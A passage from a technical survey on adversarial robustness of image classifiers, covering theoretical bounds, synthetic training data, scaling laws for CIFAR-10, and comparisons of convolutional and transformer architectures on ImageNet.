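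But an attacker can push any point across that plane, which makes the last coordinate useless. The network must then recognise each point by its position on the grid, and the classes follow no pattern across positions. With five positions per coordinate and d = 10, it must in effect store 5⁹ labels, about 2 million. With d = 784, the number of labels has 548 digits. A network with a given number of weights can produce only a limited number of labellings, and Li and colleagues used this to prove that some arrangement of classes requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d. Smaller networks make errors on at least a fixed share of the inputs. The result holds however small the attacker's limit is relative to γ, and it also applies to many models other than ReLU networks.

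The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that separation between the classes, even by a plane, does not guarantee that a moderate-sized robust network exists, but it does not show whether real images resemble the bad examples. Handwritten digits do not get their labels from an arbitrary pattern on a grid, and a network with 3.2 million weights reached 89.3% accuracy on new digits under a fairly strong attack.

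A smaller network can be enough when the data vary in few independent directions. Li and colleagues showed that if all inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension k within the d-dimensional input space, a network of size exponential in roughly k, instead of d, can be enough. (The surface has to satisfy some technical conditions, and the exponent includes a factor of log d.) They cite work that compressed MNIST digits to about 10 numbers each. For illustration, 5¹⁰ is about 10 million, which is a feasible number of weights, while 5⁷⁸⁴ is not. They also proved a lower bound that is exponential in k, so the exponential growth remains. Their positive result covers only altered inputs that stay on the surface. An attacker who changes pixels independently will usually leave it, for example by adding grey specks that no pen would produce.

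Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new images mainly because practical networks cannot represent robust classifiers, rather than because of flaws in the training algorithms. Yang and colleagues had argued that existing algorithms must be at fault, because the separation between real image classes means that smooth robust classifiers exist. A shortage of data could also be the cause, since other theoretical work has found that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. The results from the wide CIFAR-10 network are compatible with all three explanations. The network was large enough to fit its altered training images, but Mądry and colleagues compared only two widths and used the same 50,000 photographs for both.

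## CIFAR-10: exchanging network size for training data and computation

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues already fitted its altered training images almost perfectly. A larger network could hardly do better on them, so researchers turned to the data. The 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 are plenty for high ordinary accuracy but may be too few for robustness. Later studies measured how far additional images can replace additional parameters, and how much robustness a given amount of computation yields.

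### Why robust learning needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a similar network and found that it was about 50 percentage points less accurate on attacked test images than on attacked training images.

They then studied a problem simple enough for a proof. Each example is a list of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The example equals yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, such as one whose entries are all 1 or −1. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which keeps the problem just easy enough to learn from one example, by multiplying the example by its label and using the result as the weights w of a linear classifier.

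With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the score of a new example averages 10,000 in the right direction, with random fluctuations of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.25, the formula for linear models shows that the score can fall by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights include the noise of the single training example, so their average size is about 4.07, although the entries of θ have size 1. The attack therefore lowers the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.07, or about 10,200, and the classifier fails on about half of all examples.

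Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights, which reduces their average size to 2.15. The attack then removes about 5,400, and the remaining 4,600 is more than three times the random fluctuation, which has also shrunk. The robust error falls below 0.1%. The number of examples needed for robust classification grows with ε²√d, so a hundred times as many dimensions require ten times as many examples, while one is still enough for ordinary classification.

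Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant, every learning algorithm produces a classifier with a robust error close to one half, however large the network and however much computation it uses.

Robustness requires more extra examples for some kinds of data than for others. If every number in an example is exactly +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two values can learn from one example, because rounding removes changes smaller than 1. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues had learned to do something similar, and Schmidt and colleagues found that building a threshold into the model greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness on MNIST. Rounding doesn't help in the same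 way with colour photographs. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before accuracy under attack did.

The Gaussian problem makes a shortage of data a plausible cause of the gap, and adding data is the way to test that. The Gaussian problem does not show how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need.

### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

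Longer training on the same photographs is a poor substitute for new ones. PGD alters each image anew on every pass, but all the versions stay inside the same small perturbation set. The harm that Rice, Wong and Kolter found from long adversarial training is now called robust overfitting. A simple remedy is early stopping, which means setting some images aside, attacking them after every pass, and saving the version of the network that does best on them. On RobustBench, the network of Rice and colleagues has 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.04% for the one from Mądry and colleagues. The newer network is also twice as wide, so early stopping accounts for an unknown part of the nine-point difference.

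Early stopping limits the damage, but there are still too few training images. Diffusion models can supply more. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps, and once trained on CIFAR-10 it can generate millions of new images. The usual measure of their quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of the synthetic images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and an FID of 0 means the statistics match.

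In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues kept the network and the number of training steps fixed and varied only the share of synthetic images.

| Share of synthetic images | Ordinary images | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

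Accuracy under attack rose by 17 points with no change in the network or the length of training. Part of the rise came from reduced overfitting, since Wu, Song and colleagues did not use early stopping, which would have helped the network trained for a thousand passes over the same 50,000 photographs.

On CIFAR-10, a generator helped even though it had learned only from the same photographs. In the Gaussian problem it could not help, because the lower bound covers every procedure that starts from the given examples, including one that first trains a generator. The gain on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests that the photographs held more information about robust classification than direct adversarial training had extracted.

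The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. On RobustBench, a WideResNet with depth 70 and width factor 16 reached 57.14% in 2020 without extra images and 66.10% in 2021 with 100 million synthetic ones. In 2023 the same design reached 70.69% with half as many images from a better generator. Other training details also changed over those years.

### 320 networks and a nearly flat curve

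Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to find out which ingredients of the published recipes mattered. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and varied

- the size (four networks with 36 to 266 million parameters),
- the nonlinear unit (ReLU or a smoother variant called GELU),
- the loss (plain adversarial training or TRADES),
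- the number of attack steps (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10),
- the length of training (100 passes, or 400 passes with a running average of the weights),
- the data (with or without 1 million synthetic images).

They then fitted a statistical model on 70% of the networks to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the recipe, and it predicted the rest well. The most informative inputs were synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters. Accuracy varied widely with the loss and with weight averaging among networks trained without synthetic images. These choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, when synthetic images were used.

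This would be expected if small datasets cause overfitting. In that case, a larger network mostly gains capacity to memorise, and it can use that capacity better with more data. But an ingredient can be useful for prediction without being a cause, and Debenedetti and colleagues offer their ranking only as a hypothesis.

For the effect of computation, they divided the range of training FLOPs into 19 parts, took the most accurate network in each, and fitted

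accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

with α = 0.01. The constant C depends on the unit of computation and cancels when one compares two budgets. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, which is 1.023, so a network at 70% would rise to about 71.6%. Since the published exponent has only two decimals, the true one could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and the result anywhere from 70.8% to 72.5%. In the same fit, carbon emissions grow with FLOPs to the power 0.95, so those 1.6 points would cost about nine times the emissions.

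The law cannot hold everywhere, because with enough computation it would predict an accuracy above 100%. The fit also covers only two orders of magnitude and is loose, explaining 76% of the variation.

Another weakness is that Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce a published result. They copied a recipe for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58% in 2021, but got only 59.92%, even after carefully checking the code and settings. The best of their 320 networks reached 60.14%. If the exponent is taken at face value, getting from 59.92% to 63.58% through computation alone would take nearly 400 times as much. Some unidentified detail of the training therefore made more difference than the entire range of computation in the study. The results also have no error margins, because one large network took more than 16 days to train on four graphics processors and the team did not have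 the resources to repeat runs.

### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues trained every network with TRADES and ten attack steps, and varied the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the image quality. Their eight WideResNets had 6 to 316 million parameters. They produced seven sets of synthetic images with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Five sets came from one diffusion model, run for 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps, since fewer steps give cruder images.

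Four of the sets contained 100 million images, and the networks trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million of them. The other three contained 30 million. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so D counts new images. After training, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and recorded the TRADES loss. They described it by the formula

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

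The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. The third remains however large N and D become. Image quality enters through

B′ = B × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = E × (1 + FID)^0.16

and the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Worse images raise the floor E′. They also lower B′, which means that adding more of them removes less of the loss.

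For a network with 267 million parameters and 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, which sum to 0.734. Another fit converts the loss L to accuracy under PGD as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, or 70.7% here. The floor of 0.561 makes up more than three quarters of the loss, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can lower it.

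The formula also predicted the results on two sets of images that were not used to fit it. It did poorly on the crudest set, so Bartoldson and colleagues used a more complicated formula there, in which poor images stop helping sooner. Both formulas represent a network only by its number of parameters, regardless of how they are divided between depth and width.

### Splitting a budget between network and data

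A convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image. In these WideResNets, one forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter, and a training step takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes. The total is close to

F = 7,822 × N × D

For a fixed budget F, a network that is 1% larger can train on about 1% fewer images. The first term of the loss then falls by about α per cent of its value, and the second rises by about β per cent of its value. At the best split these changes cancel, so

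α × A/N^α = β × B′/D^β

If the two sides were unequal, shifting some computation from one use to the other would still lower the loss. Replacing D by F/(7,822 × N) and solving for N gives

N* = G × (F/7,822)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) × (F/7,822)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/(βB′))^(1/(α+β)). Because α and β are nearly equal, both outer exponents are close to one half. Bartoldson and colleagues give them as 0.48 for the network and 0.52 for the data, so ten times the computation should go into a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. Language models trained without attacks follow a similar rule.

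Poor images change how additional computation is best divided between network size and training data. For the crudest images, Bartoldson and colleagues read the best combinations directly off the training curves and found exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images. With ten times the computation, the best combination is therefore a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images.

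The previous record-holder among plain WideResNets had 267 million parameters and trained on the equivalent of 2,000 passes over CIFAR-10, or 100 million images, so its training took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. For the same amount of computation, the formula, with its rounded constants and an FID of 1.65, gives an optimum of about 93 million parameters and 290 million images. By this estimate, the network was nearly three times too large for the computation used to train it.

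### Smaller networks, longer training

Someone who will run a classifier many times may want a network smaller than N*, because each run takes less computation. Halving the network multiplies the first term of the loss by 2^0.24, or 1.18. To compensate, the second term has to shrink by about 17%, which takes 2.3 times as many images because D enters only to the power 0.23. Training a network half the size on 2.3 times the data takes 1.14 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues put the increase at about 10%, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the published exponents. The same calculation for other sizes gives the following multiples of the training computation at the best split.

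| Network size | Training images | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.3 | 1.14 |
| 1/4 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 1/10 | 208 | 21 |
| 1/20 | no number is enough | – |

A network slightly smaller than the best size needs only a little more data and computation to compensate, but the extra amount rises steeply as the network shrinks. Below about a twentieth of the best size, data cannot make up for the missing parameters, because the first term alone is larger than the two terms together at the best split. Even these figures may understate the disadvantage of small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded from the fit networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because some of them did worse than the formula predicted. Including them changed the constants only slightly.

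To check the recommendation, they trained a 79-million-parameter network with the same training computation as the 267-million-parameter network, which was enough for about 340 million images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The 0.9-point gain is 90 of the 10,000 test images, and the rounded constants predict less than half a point, so its exact size means little. The important result is that a network with less than a third of the parameters did at least as well for the same training computation.

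Results from Wu, Song and colleagues agree with this for a different kind of network, the vision transformer. Their smaller model reached 72.52% after 6,000 passes. The larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000, with each training step taking just over three times as long. Training longer and enlarging the network therefore worked about equally well for the same computing time.

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, with one real photograph for every seven synthetic images. The synthetic images came from a set of 300 million distinct ones. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on ordinary images. The formula predicts about 73.7% under PGD, where accuracy is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

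### Where the two scaling studies disagree

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that adding computation is neither an effective nor an efficient way to achieve robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record by allocating computation differently and then using more of it. Extrapolated from 60.14%, the law with exponent 0.01 predicts that reaching 73.71% would take several hundred million times the computation. The run that reached that accuracy used perhaps 30 times as much as the largest of the 320 runs.

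Most of the difference comes from the data. The 320 networks were trained repeatedly on at most 1 million synthetic images, while the record network had 300 million from better generators. Some of the extra computation in the earlier study went into more attack steps and more passes, which don't add new images. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that accuracy grew faster with computation when they added synthetic data. The unexplained 3.7-point shortfall in their reproduction also lowers all their results relative to the published ones.

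The rates of improvement hardly conflict once both use plenty of good images. The record network used about seven times the computation of the 79-million network and gained 2.1 points. The law predicts a gain of 1.4 points with an exponent of 0.01, and 2.1 points with an exponent of 0.015, which would also round to about 0.01.

The seemingly contradictory findings on network size can also both be right, because the two studies made different comparisons. Debenedetti and colleagues compared networks trained for the same number of passes and found that size matters more with synthetic data, while Bartoldson and colleagues compared networks at equal computation and found that the best existing network was too large.

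A power law for accuracy has no upper limit, while the three-term formula levels off. For practical purposes, though, the two teams agree that scaling present methods alone will not solve the problem. The teams are not fully independent, because Bhavya Kailkhura worked on both studies.

### A ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters and unlimited images of perfect quality, the loss would fall to E = 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%. With images at an FID of 1.65, the limit is about 84%. These figures are extrapolated from networks with accuracies of about 74% or less, and the more complicated formula has a minimum loss of 0.52, which would limit accuracy to about 87%.

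Progress towards the ceiling is slow. If the budget is split optimally, ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the remaining removable loss. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with perfect images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. By the rounded formula, this means training a network with some 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion distinct images, which would reach 88.7%. A thousandth of that computation would give 87.4%, so the estimate depends heavily on how close to the ceiling a network must come to count as matching human performance.

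The ceiling may exist because some images in the perturbation set no longer show the labelled object. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their record network. Three people classified the attacked versions and later the originals, and GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had in effect changed the image to show a different animal or vehicle. The other invalid images did not clearly show any object.

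The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked images. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three belonged to the research team and knew the dataset, and a different rule for validity would give a different count. The attack also searched for changes that fool this network, not people, so 90.46% does not strictly measure human robustness. A different network would lead to different altered images and perhaps a different share of invalid ones.

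Invalid images explain only part of the present shortfall, accounting for 7.3 of the network's 26.3 points of error. Without them its accuracy is 79.49%, compared with a human average of 96.46%. Invalid images may also do harm during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that the ten-step training attack had turned into something between a horse and a dog, while the label stayed "horse".

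The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore includes some changes that alter the content of an image and excludes many that do not. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an attack that reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10% by shifting hue and saturation while preserving brightness.

### The record in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first for this perturbation set. The list had become fairly static. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, counted 98 CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ limit, none published after 2024.

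Two higher figures exist. MeanSparse, an add-on for trained networks, suppresses small deviations of a network's internal values from their averages. Applied to the record network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* calls the result the most robust model on that basis. But a further attack, which uses a smooth approximation of the added operation to compute gradients, lowered the figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest known value. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the same attack lowered it to 68.94%. In both cases the modified network ended up less accurate under attack than the original, so there is no sign that MeanSparse made either network more robust.

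Wu, Song and colleagues reported the other figure, 74.97% under AutoAttack, for their larger vision transformer. They trained it for 10,000 passes, or about 500 million image presentations, using a pool of 50 million synthetic images. It classified 95.76% of ordinary images correctly, two points more than the record WideResNet. The 74.97% figure comes from the developers' own test, and the network was not on the RobustBench list in April 2026. If confirmed, it is the best attack-tested accuracy for this perturbation set, though certified accuracy at the same limit is far lower.

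## Convolutional networks and transformers: separating design from training

The scaling formula for CIFAR-10 leaves out where a network's parameters are and what kind of layer contains them. Measuring the effect of these differences requires varying only the design while holding size and training fixed. Few experiments do this, and many published comparisons change the training as well.

### Moving parameters out of the last stage

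Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, came close to separating design from training for one family of networks. They started from a WideResNet of depth 34 and width factor 10, which has three stages of five blocks each, with two convolutions per block. From one stage to the next, the image's height and width halve and the number of filters doubles. A block in the last stage therefore has about 16 times as many weights as one in the first, and the last stage holds roughly three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters.

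One study gave each of a network's three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. Under a 20-step PGD attack, some networks with about 20 million parameters were more accurate than networks with more than 80 million. Among the networks with about 20 million, accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points. The five best all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. The standard layout of 5, 5 and 5 ranked 45th.

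Removing blocks from either of the first two stages of the standard layout lowered accuracy under attack, but removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the last stage also helped. Cutting its width factor from 10 to 4 gave a network with 17 million parameters and about 55% accuracy under attack, compared with about 52% for the standard network. Removing the last stage entirely lowered accuracy by 2 points.

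Fewer parameters do not always mean less computation. The winning network has half as many parameters as the standard network but 17 blocks instead of 15. Each block takes about the same amount of computation whatever its stage, because the later stages process smaller images. The winning network therefore needs about an eighth more computation per image than the standard network, while the network with the narrow last stage needs less.

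Picking the best of 125 networks by their results on the test images probably exaggerates the benefit. Huang and colleagues then used AutoAttack to compare two networks of about 67 million parameters, one with the standard shape and one with the narrower last stage.

| Training | Standard shape | Narrower last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 53.5% |
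| MART (stresses misclassified images) | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| With 500,000 extra images | 61.0% | 61.6% |

For plain adversarial training, the gain is 0.9 points here but 2.3 points under 20-step PGD. The new shape helped in every row here, by at most 1.6 points, while the extra images raised both networks' scores by at least 8 points.

*RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in networks with four stages, which were more robust when depth increased from stage to stage and then dropped sharply in the last. It also found that three width settings that each improved robustness separately made the network less robust when combined.

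Huang and colleagues explain the effect of the last stage through the Lipschitz constant. For a network with random Gaussian weights, they proved that the expected constant is at most the product, over all layers, of

σ × (√h_in + √h_out)

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, and h_in and h_out are the numbers of units before and after it. Wider layers increase the factors and extra layers add more of them. But this is only an upper bound, and it concerns random weights. Programmers usually set the initial σ in proportion to 1/√h, which cancels the growth with width. Measurements on the trained networks give the explanation partial support. Narrowing the last stage lowered the measured constant and improved robustness, but narrowing the second stage lowered the constant without improving robustness.

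### Wider networks and stronger regularisation

Extra width can also go to waste because the training objective does not suit it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, wrote the loss for a training image as

L(x) + λ × [ max over δ in S of L(x + δ) − L(x) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second, called robust regularisation, penalises the rise in loss that an attack can cause. Setting λ = 1 gives plain adversarial training, and TRADES has the same form with a different measure of the change. Wu, Chen and colleagues define perturbation stability as the share of images for which the network's answer, right or wrong, stays the same under every permitted change to the image. A robust answer must be both correct and stable.

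They trained WideResNets of depth 34 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, three times per setting. Average accuracy under 20-step PGD was as follows.

| λ | Width factor 1 | Width factor 5 | Width factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.8% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| 9 | 48.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 12 | 47.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| 18 | 47.0% | 55.4% | 56.4% |

Doubling the width factor from 5 to 10 brought no gain with λ = 6, the usual value, but brought a full point with λ = 18. To save computation, researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it for large ones, which would have hidden this gain.

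The two conditions for robustness respond differently to width. At λ = 6, ordinary accuracy rose from 76.3% to 84.9% between the narrowest network and the widest, but stability fell from 69.3% to 67.3%. To explain the fall, Wu, Chen and colleagues studied networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. They proved that, near a given image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is at most of the order of √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. An attack can raise the loss by at most its permitted size times the largest gradient, so quadrupling the width doubles the bound on that increase. A larger λ reduces the gradients. The theorem gives only an upper bound, but the gradients they measured during real training also grew with width.

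They also found a way to choose λ with less computation. They recorded the ratio between the two terms of the loss in a well-tuned narrow network, then adjusted λ automatically while training a wide one to keep the same ratio. For the widest network, this took 50 hours of processor time and reached 56.5%, compared with 192 hours and 56.4% when they tried six values by hand.

In their experiments on depth and width by stage, Huang and colleagues trained all 125 networks with λ = 1, so a larger λ might have given some of the benefit they obtained by shrinking the last stage.

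### Four robust networks for ImageNet

For ImageNet, the usual limit is ε = 4/255, and there are more designs to choose from. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional, but ConvNeXt is a recent revision of ResNet based on ideas from transformers. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage, so its layout resembles a convolutional network's.

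In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list one network of each kind. They wanted to compare robust networks with human observers, not to rank designs.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
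| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The networks in the table differ in size and training as well as design, so design alone may not explain why Swin ranks first and ResNet last. The largest networks have more than four times as many parameters as the ResNet. The ResNet was trained on a shorter schedule with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same step size for every weight. The other three were trained for 300 passes over the data with AdamW, which adapts the step size to each weight, and with stronger augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training images such as crops and blends. All four were trained against three-step PGD, one of the few things they had in common.

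ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L come closest to a fair comparison, because their sizes and training schedules are nearly the same. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points under AutoAttack. The test used 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and so the lead may be partly due to chance.

The accuracies come from the benchmark that Liu, Dong and colleagues published in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). They concluded that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and attributed Swin's success to attention combined with a staged layout. ConvNeXt-L weakens this conclusion, since it has the stages but no attention and does almost as well as Swin.

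Liu and colleagues explain why one earlier study found transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another found no advantage. The two studies had tested at different values of ε, so Liu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of ε.

### What remains after equal training

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, applied the same sequence of training improvements to several designs of similar size, including ConvNeXt-T (28.6 million parameters) and ViT-S (22.1 million). They also tested each with a different stem, the part that first processes the image. The standard stem cuts the image into separate patches, while the new one applies a few small overlapping convolutions and adds few parameters. Accuracy under AutoAttack, measured on 5,000 images, changed as follows.

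| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T, new stem | ViT-S, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 passes from random weights | 37.1% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Starting from an ordinary trained network | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| With strong augmentation as well | 46.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| With 300 passes instead of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Better training raised every network by 11 to 14 points. ConvNeXt's advantage over ViT changed with the training and never exceeded 7.3 points. With the standard stem, it was 5.3 points in the first row, then 2.5, 7.3 and 4.6. With the new stem, ViT was ahead by 2.1 points in the second row and behind by 1.4 in the last. Strong augmentation helped ConvNeXt within 50 passes, but ViT needed longer training to benefit from it, so someone who stopped after the third row would greatly overestimate ConvNeXt's advantage.

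A third design helps identify the source of that advantage. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S divides the image into patches and keeps the same resolution throughout, like ViT, but uses convolutions instead of attention. With the standard stem, it scored 31.7%, 38.9%, 38.5% and 44.2% in the four rows, each within a point of ViT-S's score. With the layout unchanged, replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference. With the new stem, the version with attention scored about 2 points higher after full training.

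A staged layout, in which resolution falls step by step, therefore seems to matter more than the type of layer. Singh and colleagues list two transformers of almost equal size that another team had trained for the same 90 passes with three attack steps. Swin-B, which has stages, reached 48.1%, while ViT-B, which does not, reached 43.0%. In another pair, which a single team trained for 300 passes with three attack steps, Swin-B reached 56.2% and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that also has stages, reached 55.8%.

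The second row of the table isn't a perfectly equal comparison. The networks with the standard stem started from publicly available weights, which came from various training recipes, while those with the new stem had a further 100 passes of ordinary training before adversarial training began. Only the first row isolates the stem's effect, which was 0.5 points for ConvNeXt and 2.6 for ViT.

Published results for one architecture can differ as much as results for different architectures. Singh and colleagues list ViT-S networks from four teams, including their own, with accuracies from 36.6% to 44.0%. This range of about 7.5 points is as large as the gap between ResNet-101 and ViT-B in the table from Reznik and colleagues. The number of attack steps explains little of it. Using one step instead of two lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with the new stem by 1.1 points, from 47.5% to 46.4%.

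When a ResNet is trained on the same schedule as a transformer, most of its disadvantage disappears. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S for 100 passes each, and the two networks reached 35.5% and 36.6% robust accuracy, respectively. But both were trained only against ℓ∞ changes, and when Singh and colleagues attacked them with ℓ2 changes of length 2, the ResNet kept 18.2% accuracy and the transformer 41.4%.

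For larger networks, too, the best design depends on the perturbation set. After 250 passes with the new stem, ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than ViT-B under the ℓ∞ attack (56.1% against 54.7%) but less accurate under the ℓ2 attack (49.1% against 56.3%). For ConvNeXt-T trained from random weights, the new stem raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 28.9% to 40.2%. Singh and colleagues could not explain why the stem helps so much against perturbations absent from training.

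### Thirty-six architectures and one cheap method

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made a larger comparison in *Defense That Attacks*. They trained 36 architectures on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 using free adversarial training, which uses every batch of images four times in a row. Each time, a single backward pass provides the gradients for updating both the image and the weights. This avoids the separate attack steps that make ordinary adversarial training computationally intensive. Some of their results under 20-step PGD are listed here. The number after the slash in a ViT's name is the side of a patch in pixels.

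| Network | Parameters | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 5.3 million | 49.8% | 34.8% | 13.6% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 45.3% | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| ResNet152 | 60.4 million | 47.0% | 33.0% | 14.1% |
| EfficientNetB7 | 66.7 million | 55.2% | 40.8% | 18.5% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 86.6 million | 52.5% | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| ViT-Base/32 | 88.2 million | 42.6% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
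| ViT-Large/16 | 304.3 million | 54.7% | 36.6% | 12.6% |

The number of parameters predicts these results poorly. EfficientNetB0, a compact convolutional network, did better at ε = 2/255 than a ResNet with 11 times as many parameters. The two ViT-Base networks have nearly the same number of parameters, yet the one with smaller patches was about 9 points more accurate under that attack. It divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches instead of 49, so it uses roughly four times the computation.

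The ranking also changes with ε. ViT-Large leads ResNet50 by 9 points at 1/255 but trails it slightly at 4/255, which supports Liu and colleagues' advice to test over a range of ε values.

Awad and colleagues say they trained all 36 networks identically, but their appendix lists different settings. The convolutional networks used SGD without augmentation and trained until the loss on ordinary images stopped improving. The transformers used Adam, which is related to AdamW, and trained for a fixed 300 passes with random crops. Comparisons within each group are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two groups. All the figures come from one kind of attack, so a stronger test could lower some more than others.

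The study mainly examined whether altered images that fool one network also fool others. Images altered to fool adversarially trained networks reduced the accuracy of other adversarially trained networks to 13.2% on average, compared with 48.1% for images altered to fool ordinary networks. The attack limited alterations to 16/255, eight times the limit used in training. The effect also occurred between convolutional networks and transformers, so adversarial training appears to give different designs some of the same weaknesses.

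Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, proposed effective dimensionality as a better predictor of robustness than the number of parameters. It measures how many independent directions of change in the weights have a noticeable effect on the loss. If c₁, c₂, … are the curvatures of the loss in those directions after training, and z is a chosen positive constant, the effective dimensionality is

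c₁/(c₁ + z) + c₂/(c₂ + z) + …

A direction with a curvature far above z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with a curvature far below z adds almost 0. For a network with four weights, z = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, the sum is about 2.4. Khachaturov and Mullins found that robustness rose almost linearly as effective dimensionality fell among ResNets and YOLO networks, which detect objects in images. This result is a correlation. The measure also requires a trained network, so it cannot be used to choose a design before training. Since the curvatures depend on both design and training, it cannot separate their effects.

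### The price in ordinary accuracy

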